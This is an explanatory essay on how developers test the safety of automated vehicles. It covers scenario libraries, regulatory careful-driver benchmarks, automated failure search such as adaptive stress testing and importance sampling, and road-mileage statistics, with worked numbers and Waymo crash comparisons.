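The total is 0.0305 serious injuries per million kilometres, which the developer could compare with the rate for human drivers. The rarest scenario contributes about four fifths of the total and has the least data. If the engineers saw it five times in a million recorded kilometres, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 occurrences per million kilometres, so the last row could be anything from 0.008 to 0.058.

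The estimate can also be wrong if it treats related conditions as independent. In winter, the sun is low when commuters fill the road, so close cut-ins may be more frequent then. If the sun is low for 2 per cent of the distance driven but 6 per cent of the 500 close cut-ins happen in low sun, there are 30 such cut-ins, while assuming independence would give only 10. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low.

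Of the three factors, crash probability needs the most care when the perception network cannot be inspected. Many simulations give the planner a perfect list of objects, so they measure only how well the car plans and brakes. If the detector misses the stopped car once in 50 encounters and nothing else catches the error, the crash probability in the last row rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, which triples that row's result.

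### The careful driver of UN Regulation 157

A developer also needs to know which crashes count as failures, since no car can avoid every collision. UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. Op den Camp and de Gelder quote its general requirement that the system shall not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it.

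The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives numerical values for this driver's reactions. In a cut-in, timing starts when the other car moves sideways by more than cars normally wander within a lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and the brakes act 0.75 seconds later. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver treats the situation as an emergency once the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls to 2 seconds.

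At 100 km/h, with the other car at 70 km/h, such a driver uses up about 16.5 metres of the gap before the speeds match. If the gap was 20 metres when timing began, the driver avoids the crash, so an automated car that hits the other car fails the benchmark. If the gap was 12 metres, the driver also crashes, at a closing speed of about 28 km/h, so a collision doesn't count as a failure for the automated car.

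The numbers are defensible, but some rest on little evidence. The 0.75 seconds is what Japanese police and courts use. The braking figure comes from drivers with special training, who brake harder than ordinary drivers (0.689 g). The association took the 0.4 seconds from a simulator test with 20 ordinary drivers, who took about 0.8 seconds at the first cut-in and 0.4 at the second, when they were expecting it.

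The regulation is much more specific about traffic than about the conditions that affect perception. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) found both the regulation and the 2019 version of ISO 21448 rather unspecific about important environmental conditions.

### Ten billion cut-ins

Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion concrete scenarios. At one second per simulation, 1,000 machines would need about 116 days to run them all, for one logical scenario and one version of the software. Adding the height of the sun as an eleventh parameter extends this to more than three years. The Japanese association lists 15 parameters for cut-ins and two related manoeuvres, none of which concerns weather or light. With ten values for each of these 15 parameters, the same machines would need about 32,000 years.

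Even this grid, if it tested gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, would miss the 16.5-metre gap at which the careful driver just avoids the crash. Engineers therefore choose values near the boundaries they expect, or look for boundaries with search algorithms, which the next section covers. Shinde and colleagues, citing work by Amersbach and Winner, report that computers still cannot run as many scenarios as statistics would require.

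Developers who run only a small part of the grid need a measure of how much they have covered. Situation coverage counts the kinds of situation tested. A developer who runs one test for each of the 24 Japanese motorway scenarios reaches 100 per cent, even though a car that handles a gap of 40 metres may crash at 18 metres. Shinde and colleagues propose instead counting the behaviours the car must be capable of, and they list 21, such as responding to a cut-in. Their measure has the same weakness if the developer tests each behaviour only under easy conditions.

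Combinatorial coverage applies to the parameters within a logical scenario. The usual version requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one test. Ten parameters with ten values each have 4,500 such pairs, and because each test contains 45 of them, a couple of hundred tests can be enough, compared with ten billion to test every full combination. However, these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a silver car are present together.

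A third approach compares the tested values with those in real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe one such measure, by de Gelder and others, based on the distance between two probability distributions. A developer can use it to detect that too many of the tested cut-ins are gentle. Very rare events hardly affect the distance, however, so a library can match ordinary traffic closely without containing any of them.

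Each of these measures is a share of what people have already listed or recorded. A developer with full pairwise coverage of speed, gap and lane width has no coverage of the sun's height if nobody made it a parameter. Estimating how much a library lacks requires evidence from the road, which is the subject of a later section.

### Perception in a library made for traffic

The main objection concerns the choice of parameters. A traffic engineer treats two cut-ins with the same speeds and gap as the same test, but a neural detector receives millions of pixel values that also depend on paint, shadows and flaws in the image. If the vehicle cutting in is a van with a photograph of an empty road printed across its back, the detector may miss it, even though a planner with a correct list of objects would process it as an ordinary van. Engineers can record an object's colour and material in the PEGASUS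 layers, but the layers do not help them decide which of countless visual details to vary.

Scholtes and colleagues concede part of this. They note that engineers can test a planning function without roadside structures or weather, but that both affect a perception function. They also expect perception to require additions to the model, such as reflections, dirt and the materials of many more objects. They think engineers may be unable to describe these independently of the car whose sensors observe them. But the scenarios were reusable because they did not depend on any one car.

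Defenders of libraries reply that a library can include a separate class of scenarios for perception. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads, does this. Developers set test objectives, define the relevant range of scenarios and look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They derive critical scenarios from these factors, choose concrete values, assign each test to a simulator, track or road, and evaluate the results. Separate annexes cover critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. The perception annex is 21 pages long, compared with six for the traffic annex.

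The Japanese framework uses the same three classes and explains the reasoning behind them. There are infinitely many traffic situations, but cameras, radar and lidar work by a limited number of physical principles. Engineers can therefore cover the causes of failure by listing the ways light or radio waves can fail to deliver a usable signal, without listing every street. For each sensor, the association draws up a large table with possible causes in the rows and mechanisms in the columns. The camera's rows include mud on the windscreen, low sun, coloured road surfaces, shadows of guardrails and backgrounds similar in colour to the target. Even with such a disturbance, the car must avoid a collision in every traffic scenario where one is preventable. A developer would therefore repeat the cut-in with the sun low and the windscreen dirty.

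This answers the cruder form of the objection, that libraries ignore light and texture altogether. It is convincing for the sensor itself, since fog weakens a lidar pulse in the same way whatever software processes the echo. It is much less convincing for the network that processes a camera's images. To limit the number of tests, the association lets engineers test representative causes from a group that shares a mechanism. Mud, ice and a passing wiper can all hide part of the image, so a test with mud may stand for the other two. But a detector trained on many images with wipers and few with ice could cope with a wiper and fail with ice, even if both hide the same pixels.

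One column of the camera table is headed "Not in learning data", so the association recognises that a detector can fail because its training images lacked something. These gaps cannot be worked out from the laws of optics. They differ from one developer to the next and can change whenever a developer retrains the network.

The scenario-based analysis in ISO 34502 considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and explicitly neglects "the limitations of a machine learning algorithm to classify a detected object correctly". ISO sensibly reasons that an analysis that depends little on how a car is built can be applied to many cars, and that a regulator can use it without knowing their internal design. For the weaknesses of a particular system, the standard refers readers to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, whose analyses start from the system itself. But engineers who apply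 ISO 21448 to a neural detector usually know the detector's weaknesses only through the conditions in which it has failed.

A library can still cover such weaknesses once somebody has found them. Adee and colleagues linked missed vehicles to dense traffic, a condition that any developer could add as a parameter. The van with the printed road is harder to cover, because somebody has to suspect that the picture matters before adding it. The Japanese association sorts accidents by whether they are foreseeable and whether they are preventable, and applies scenario tests only to those that are both. A careful driver would have braked for the van, so the crash was preventable, but nobody had foreseen that a detector would miss it. The association treats such cases as lessons for the next generation of systems.

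## The case for searching automatically for failures

A scenario library contains only situations that somebody imagined or recorded. Supporters of automated search would let an algorithm choose the tests. The algorithm runs the vehicle's software in simulated traffic, measures how close the car came to a crash, and uses the result to pick a more dangerous test. It can find cases where the detector misses a pedestrian even if nobody suspected the failure or can explain it. The developer needs a simulator, a written safety requirement and a working copy of the software, and can repeat the search after every update.

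*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. Engineers can prove some properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. The survey concludes that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large systems.

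### Three tasks

The search varies "disturbances", meaning anything in the surroundings that can affect the car, such as another driver's braking, a pedestrian's pace or noise in a sensor reading. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the car break the requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence most likely to occur in real traffic. Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failing sequences.

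For a cut-in, falsification might find a failure in which another car swerves in 5 metres ahead and brakes as hard as it can. The developer may learn little from this failure if it is very rare or impossible to avoid. Most-likely failure analysis might find a failure in a gentler cut-in that happens every week. To check the system against an acceptance criterion, the developer needs an estimate of the failure probability.

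### A score that leads towards the crash

If one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, choosing cut-ins at random wastes nearly every run. Engineers therefore replace "crash" or "no crash" with a number, called robustness, that measures how far the car was from breaking a requirement. They often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "for the next ten seconds, the gap to the car ahead is always at least 2 metres". For this requirement, robustness is the smallest gap in those ten seconds, minus 2 metres.

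In the cut-in from the previous section, the careful driver uses up about 16.5 metres of the gap. If the automated car reacts in the same way and starts from 30 metres, the robustness is 11.5. From 20 metres it is 1.5. From 18 metres it is −0.5, which means the car has broken the requirement even though the two cars never touched. The first two scores already show that a shorter starting gap is more dangerous.

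Simulated annealing is one of the simpler algorithms that use such scores. It makes a small random change to the current cut-in, simulates the new version and compares the two. If the new cut-in breaks the requirement, the search ends. If it is more dangerous than the old one but doesn't break the requirement, the algorithm continues from there. If it is safer, the algorithm still adopts it with probability exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase in robustness and β is a setting. With β = 1, a cut-in whose robustness is 1 metre higher has a 37 per cent chance of being adopted. Accepting some safer cut-ins helps the search leave a spot where every small change makes the cut-in safer but a larger change would make it much more dangerous.

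Such optimisers need only one score per run, so they work even if a supplier keeps the internal state of its software secret. They work less well on long tests, because if the other driver can act differently every tenth of a second, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the test.

Robustness is probably a better guide to planning errors than to perception errors. The smallest gap shrinks steadily as the cut-in gets closer, but a detector may find a pedestrian against every background except one, and the scores will look normal until the search tries that background. The detector's confidence could help guide the search, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.55 is a warning if the threshold is 0.5. However, engineers who use the confidence score are no longer treating the system entirely as a black box, and a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands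 may not produce one.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee (2018) observes in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that no developer can eliminate every failure in an environment as unpredictable as traffic, so it matters which failures are most likely. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the agent chooses disturbances to try to make the vehicle fail, and the simulator calculates what happens next.

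At every step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is close to zero for ordinary behaviour and strongly negative for a rare event. If the run ends without a failure, the agent also receives a large penalty. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent with the highest total reward has found the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

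Suppose a pedestrian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping abruptly in the road, which would cause a collision. A collision would also happen if she sped up, a van hid her and a sensor reading was slightly off, all in the same run. Each of these three events has an independent probability of 1 in 20, so their combined probability is 1 in 8,000. If we ignore the ordinary steps, the agent's reward is −6.9 for the abrupt stop and −9.0 for the other sequence, so it learns to make her stop. The penalty for a run without a failure must be larger than 6.9, or the agent would do best by letting everyone behave normally.

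Lee tested the method on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the agent, discovered likelier failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently. It left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to later work. The early version for cars also needed access to the vehicle's internal state and a separate run for every starting condition. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) redesigned the agent to remove both restrictions and tried it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Lee's differential variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help a developer find what a software update has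 broken.

A reward for likely failures doesn't encourage variety, so a hundred counterexamples may all reveal the same defect. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same types of failure. It reduces both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning more generally. Its remedy, demonstrated only in a simple grid world, is to track how thoroughly the algorithm has sampled each situation.

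### Importance sampling, with numbers

This narrowness is one argument for estimating the probability of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that an estimate describes the whole range of failures, whereas falsification tends to converge on one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) adds that estimation can also accomplish the other two tasks, because an algorithm must find failures to estimate their probability and can then identify the most likely one.

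Plain simulation samples traffic situations at the frequency with which they occur in reality and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is one in a million per run, the relative standard error of the estimated probability after N runs is about 1/√(N × 0.000001). To reduce that error to 10 per cent, the developer needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is

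P = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in failure.

The distribution q is called the proposal. If a situation is 1,000 times more frequent under the proposal, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose an ideally shaped proposal multiplies the probability of every failing situation by 100,000, so that one run in ten fails. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. After 900 runs, the developer has about 90 failures, and the estimate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is √(0.9 / (900 × 0.1)), or 10 per cent. Plain simulation needs 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

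An even better proposal would, in theory, draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every run would then give the exact answer. But as Corso and colleagues point out, constructing this proposal requires the probability that the developer is trying to estimate, so algorithms have to learn a good proposal from the failures they have found so far.

That dependence can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the one-in-a-million risk is made up of 0.4 in a million from abrupt cut-ins and 0.6 in a million from a stationary lorry that appears when the car ahead changes lane. The proposal has learned to make cut-ins more aggressive and never produces a stationary lorry. After 900 runs it again yields about 90 crashes, and the estimate is 0.4 in a million with a standard error of 0.04. The true value is fifteen standard errors higher. The developer could not tell this from the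 results, because the standard error measures only the scatter among the situations the proposal draws.

The requirement that q(x) be greater than zero wherever a failure is possible rules this case out, but meeting that requirement doesn't help much. If the proposal produces the failure with the lorry once in a million runs, a series of 900 runs has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. In the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, a single crash has a weight of 0.6 and pushes the estimate to more than 600 times the true value. The errors cancel on average, so the method is still statistically unbiased, but nearly every developer who used it would get an answer that is too low. Corso and colleagues recommend treating very large weights as a sign of a poor proposal, but that check works only if one of the heavily weighted situations occurs in the runs.

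### Traffic trained to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to continuous traffic. The surrounding cars follow a model of normal driving based on recordings from Michigan. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of these cars makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as an abrupt lane change. A separate formula determines which car and which manoeuvre by estimating the risk of a crash within about a second. The team then weights each crash as in the example above.

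Such a network is hard to train because most moments of a drive are uneventful, and the few informative ones get lost among them. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical moments from the training data and join up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". They first tried it on a simpler task, causing as many crashes as possible with the eight cars nearest to the automated one. Each of these cars had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which gave about 1.4 trillion combinations at every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. After the team removed 99.3 per cent of the steps, the network learned to cause crashes, including some that depended on timing between several cars. In one, which an expert compiling a scenario library would be unlikely to think of, a car cuts in and forces the automated car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car from behind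 changes lane and completes the crash.

For the main experiments, the team counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent either way.

| Test | Tests with ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
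| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The paper's main claim is a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The upper end comes from the test tracks, where the team used simplified models of the surrounding traffic because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. None of the speed-up figures include the computation for training the traffic, which used 500 processor cores. A developer could spread that computation over several software versions, since the same trained traffic also tested a second driving model, not used in training, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic did.

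Feng and colleagues also checked their answer by simulating about 234 million stretches of ordinary traffic on the 400-metre motorway and comparing the crash rates, types and severities with those from 3.15 million stretches of trained traffic. The results agreed within the precision of the test. This is much better evidence than most searches can offer, but crashes in ordinary traffic were so rare (0.158 per million stretches) that the benchmark contains only about 37. A type of crash that makes up 2 per cent of the total could easily be absent from it.

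In the study, the network also missed some crashes and underestimated the crash rate when it learned from traffic it was controlling. If it had not yet tried a manoeuvre that leads to a crash, it never would. Its reward also depended on keeping the scatter of the estimate small, so it could learn to avoid crashes that are hard to estimate. The team solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time and otherwise follows normal driving.

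The track tests used a real Lincoln MKZ with cameras, lidar and radar, running the open-source driving software Autoware. All the surrounding cars were virtual. The team drew them into the camera image, but according to its description of the methods, the simulation sent their positions directly to the driving software by radio. The experiment therefore bypassed the car's own detection of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues describe their results as evidence about "behavioral competency" and say they covered mainly moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in the PEGASUS model. The low crash-test numbers apply to a car that is given other road users' positions, and accelerating the tests further would not have revealed a detector that misses pedestrians in glare.

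Part of the same team has since built a simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), that can close this gap. It connects the trained traffic to a second simulator that generates camera images and lidar data, so the complete driving software can run, including perception. The team reports that it exposed hidden deficiencies in automated vehicles. Its stated aim is to uncover "unknown unsafe events", but engineers define each "adversity" beforehand by its trigger, the resulting behaviour and its probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. Several adversities can still combine in new ways with each other, with roadworks and with other drivers' reactions. The team adjusts the probabilities to match real crash statistics, which again mostly record human drivers' mistakes.

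### Searching the traffic and the images together

A search that includes perception faces an enormous number of possible images. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values. They reduce the problem by first identifying the traffic situations in which an error by the image classifier could matter.

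Their example is an emergency brake that must always keep the car more than a set distance from an obstacle, say 5 metres. They simulate it once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Using the taxi from the section on ISO 21448, which needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a test of ten seconds, the results would look like this:

| Distance to the obstacle at the start | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | What follows |
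|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 m | Breaks the requirement | Breaks the requirement | The brake is inadequate, whatever the classifier does |
| 26 to 144 m | Meets it | Breaks it | The classifier decides the outcome |
| Over 144 m | Meets it | Meets it | Errors are harmless within the ten seconds |

Dreossi and colleagues call the middle range the region of uncertainty. They examine the real classifier only in this region, by generating images and looking for mistakes. They then put each mistake back into the full simulation to see whether it leads to a violation. If it doesn't, they revise the region and try again, until they find a violation or run out of computing time.

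Dreossi and colleagues took a picture of a desert road and varied the sideways position of a car, its distance and the brightness, rather than individual pixels. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 combinations spread evenly over these properties. AlexNet tended to recognise the car when it was in one of the two lanes and to miss it in the middle of the road. They suggest that AlexNet's training images may have contained too few cars in that position.

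That is a useful lead, found without reading the network's weights, and it suggests a repair. But it is a guess about the cause, and AlexNet might instead depend on the lane marking, which a car across the centre line covers.

The method lacks some of the advantages of pure black-box testing. Engineers must be able to run the classifier separately from the rest of the software and replace it with a perfect one, which they can do in a modular system but not in a single network that runs from camera to steering wheel. They must also choose which properties to vary, and the three that Dreossi and colleagues chose would not lead the search to a van with a road printed on its back.

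### Scenarios written by language models

Language models might help choose the properties, because they are trained on a large part of the world's text, which includes descriptions of vans with pictures printed on them, escaped horses and mattresses on motorways. Some systems use language models to turn crash reports into simulated scenarios. Others start from a written description of the ODD or from logs of earlier failures.

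*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a search built around two language models that run on a laptop. The first model writes scenarios in batches of four, using descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. The second criticises each scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the result 50 times. If the system under test succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, or has more than 24 collisions, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it receives a list of recent scenarios and must write something different.

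Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot with a simple lidar, which had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about four fifths of the runs in the random scenarios and fewer in those from the language models. Its typical score was still higher in the language models' scenarios, so many of them were fairly easy, and the lower completion rate came from a minority with very poor scores.

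The scenarios come with plain-English descriptions, which Hodge and colleagues search for triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448. The descriptions of the worst cases include "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". Engineers can read these descriptions and file them in a safety case, but the descriptions do not explain why the robot failed. In one of the three worst scenarios, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs, even though, according to the description, a revision had cleared a corridor near the start to reduce crashes.

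This is a proof of concept with little bearing yet on camera perception, because the robot has no camera. The language model could only place obstacles and tiles, so its general knowledge could make little difference. Hodge and colleagues also observed that small language models keep repeating a few themes, much as the reinforcement learning agents keep repeating a few crashes.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

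A failure found by search proves that the software broke the requirement in simulation, and anyone with the same simulator can replay the run. Whether the real car would also fail depends on how realistic the simulation is. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that only tests mixing real and virtual elements reproduced real-world failures. A search that finds no failures is less conclusive, and Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect to prove such a system correct this way.

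Random sampling does at least allow a numerical statement. If a developer draws situations independently from a faithful model of traffic and sees no failure in 3 million runs, the failure probability is below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. (Corso and colleagues quote a more general inequality, which would demand about 1.8 trillion runs for the same claim, so the choice of formula matters a great deal for rare events.)

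This calculation is not valid for a directed search, because the runs are neither independent nor representative. Three million runs of an optimiser may all be small variations of one harmless cut-in. Intuitively, a good search that finds no crash is more reassuring than the same number of random drives, because it concentrates on situations where crashes seemed most likely. But that reassurance cannot be expressed as a probability without knowing how good the search is.

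Developers can also measure how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that fits between the tested points. A small value is reassuring if neighbouring situations have similar outcomes, an assumption that is usually reasonable for braking distances but less so for a neural network. Dreossi and colleagues found a desert road image that Inception-v3 misclassified even though it classified the images around it correctly. With 1,000 points on a regular grid in three dimensions, neighbouring points are a tenth of the range apart. A cube-shaped patch of failures half as wide as that spacing has a one in eight chance of containing a test.

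A developer can test the search by running it on an older version of the software with a known defect. If the search misses that defect, finding no defects in the new version means little. If it finds the defect, it can find defects of that kind. For most current searches, these are errors in reacting to traffic that the car has perceived correctly.

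## The case for road mileage, and what it leaves unseen

Scenario libraries and search algorithms cover only the conditions that engineers chose to represent. Public roads expose the car to conditions nobody selected, such as sun glare in the camera and the full variety of pedestrians' clothing, and strange hazards appear at their real frequency. Road driving also tests the whole car, including the perception that many simulations skip. Supporters of road mileage therefore want to judge safety by the crash record. They argue that if a fleet drives far enough in representative conditions and crashes less often than people do, it is safer than they are on those roads, and nobody needs to know how its neural network recognises a pedestrian.

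According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 also requires developers to use statistical testing to show that unknown scenarios pose a sufficiently low risk. Driving on real roads is the most direct test of this kind, but the distance required makes it difficult.

### How far is far enough

Betschinske and colleagues explain the distance formula in Annex C of the standard as a hypothesis test. The developer starts by assuming that the car is worse than the acceptance criterion allows, then drives it far enough that an uneventful record would be very unlikely if that were true.

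Let A be the highest acceptable number of hazardous events per kilometre. If events occur at random at this rate, their number over a distance d follows a Poisson distribution with mean A × d, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−Ad). The developer chooses α, the tolerable risk of passing an unacceptable car, sets e^(−Ad) equal to α, and solves for the distance:

d = −ln(α) / A

For a limit of one event per million kilometres and 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the car must drive 3.0 million km without an event. The developer can instead choose a test that allows one event. The probability of at most one event is e^(−Ad) × (1 + Ad), which falls to 0.05 when Ad is 4.74, so that test takes 4.7 million km.

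A car whose true rate is below the limit can easily fail the test. If its rate is a third of the limit, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the 3.0 million km without an event. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1/28 of the limit. In the longer test, a rate of one ninth of the limit gives the same chance.

The developer has to choose one of the two tests before starting. Extending the test to 4.7 million km after an event in the first 3.0 million gives the car a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of passing one that is exactly at the limit from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

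The required distance also depends on the confidence level, for which ISO sets no minimum. The standard's example uses 67 per cent, which would reduce the distance to about 1.1 million km, whereas 99 per cent would require 4.6 million km.

The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate per kilometre. The test routes must also represent the roads, weather and traffic that customers will encounter. For a car with a neural detector, the constant rate is the most problematic assumption, because it holds only while the software stays the same. Strictly speaking, kilometres driven before the detector is retrained do not count towards the new version's total.

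Fatal crashes are so rare that testing for them requires enormous distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated these distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show that they were probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring their fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

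### Splitting the target into encounters and failures

Annex C allows developers to divide the problem. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian only if there is a pedestrian, so

rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the trigger × probability of failure per trigger

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 km, a limit of one failure per million kilometres amounts to one failure in 1,000 such encounters. For 95 per cent confidence that the car meets this limit, it must get through about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Meeting that many on the road would take about 3 million km, the distance the developer hoped to avoid driving.

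The calculation saves driving only if the encounters come from somewhere else, such as a test track, a simulator or recordings. At 50 encounters a day on a track, 3,000 take 60 days. The developer also has to measure how often the trigger occurs, and that estimate is uncertain too. If the car meets 100 such pedestrians in 100,000 km, the true frequency could plausibly be 22 per cent higher. Allowing a 2.5 per cent risk of error in each of the two estimates, for a total of 5 per cent, raises the number of staged encounters to about 4,500, which is still far less work than driving 3 million km.

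The staged encounters must be as difficult as the real ones, but engineers cannot inspect the detector, so they cannot be sure which details of a real pedestrian the dummy on the track must reproduce. The result also covers only this trigger, so a detector that passes all 4,500 tests could still miss a pedestrian standing in plain view in front of a mural.

Betschinske and colleagues discuss a version that uses an event inside the system as the trigger. Needless emergency braking happens only after the software wrongly predicts a collision, and the decision logic ignores some of these predictions. If one false prediction in a hundred leads to braking, engineers can reach a conclusion sooner by counting false predictions, which are a hundred times more frequent. But they need to know this ratio, and measuring it takes additional data. Recordings from an earlier model could supply the data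 if its false predictions resemble those of the new one, but there is no established way to correct the ratio if they don't.

### Ten ways to drive less

In the Darmstadt review, Betschinske and colleagues collected ten ways of reducing road tests and rated each on four criteria: whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, which steps are still missing, and whether it works on a black box. They describe the ratings as subjective. The supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, funded the work.

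| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty | Works on a black box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous events that do no harm | The factors may depend on one another | Yes |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | Measures triggers and failures separately | Figures from older systems may not apply | Depends on the trigger |
| Use redundancy | Sets easier targets for each independent channel | Channels may fail together | No |
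| Accept less certainty | Shortens the test directly | Hard to justify | Yes |
| Test sequentially | Lets the test continue after an event | Little gain if there are no events | Yes |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge | No agreed way to put that knowledge into numbers | Yes |
| Choose demanding routes | Produces failures sooner | No proven way to correct for the choice | Mostly |
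| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses | Sensitive to how engineers measure a near miss | Depends on the measure |
| Replay recorded drives | Reuses old recordings | New sensors would have recorded different data | No |
| Test chosen scenarios | Replaces ordinary driving | No accepted threshold for coverage | Depends on the test platform |

The first approach can greatly reduce the distance a test must cover. Suppose another car is following closely in one out of ten needless stops, the following driver fails to stop in half of those cases, and one in five of the resulting collisions injures somebody. Then one needless stop in a hundred causes an injury. A limit of one injury per million kilometres would permit one needless stop every 10,000 km, and the test would shrink from 3 million km to 30,000 km. These three fractions are invented, and a real developer would have to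 justify the ones they used. The fractions may also depend on how the automated car drives, since a car that keeps to quiet roads will have fewer cars behind it.

Bayesian statistics can reduce the distance a test appears to require without any new evidence. The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing the developer's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the car must drive the familiar 3.0 million km. Under Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, 1.9 million km is enough. Betschinske and colleagues say that changing the statistical method does not justify driving less. A prior could legitimately include experience with an earlier vehicle, but small software changes can alter a car's behaviour so much that the experience no longer applies.

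Extreme value analysis estimates crash rates from near misses, much as engineers estimate the height of a very rare flood from ordinary ones. In studies of ordinary driving, its estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less distance than the basic test. It seems best suited to failures that develop gradually, such as following too closely. A vehicle whose detector misses one unusual pedestrian may have kept a comfortable distance from everyone else, so its near misses would not help predict that collision.

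Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road tests. Even scenario-based testing, which they expect to shape the field, needs road data to show that its scenarios cover real traffic. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer technical specification, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. For higher levels of automation, the formula in Annex C gives distances that no developer could drive before release.

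### Waymo's 271 million miles

A company can drive such distances after release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
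|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
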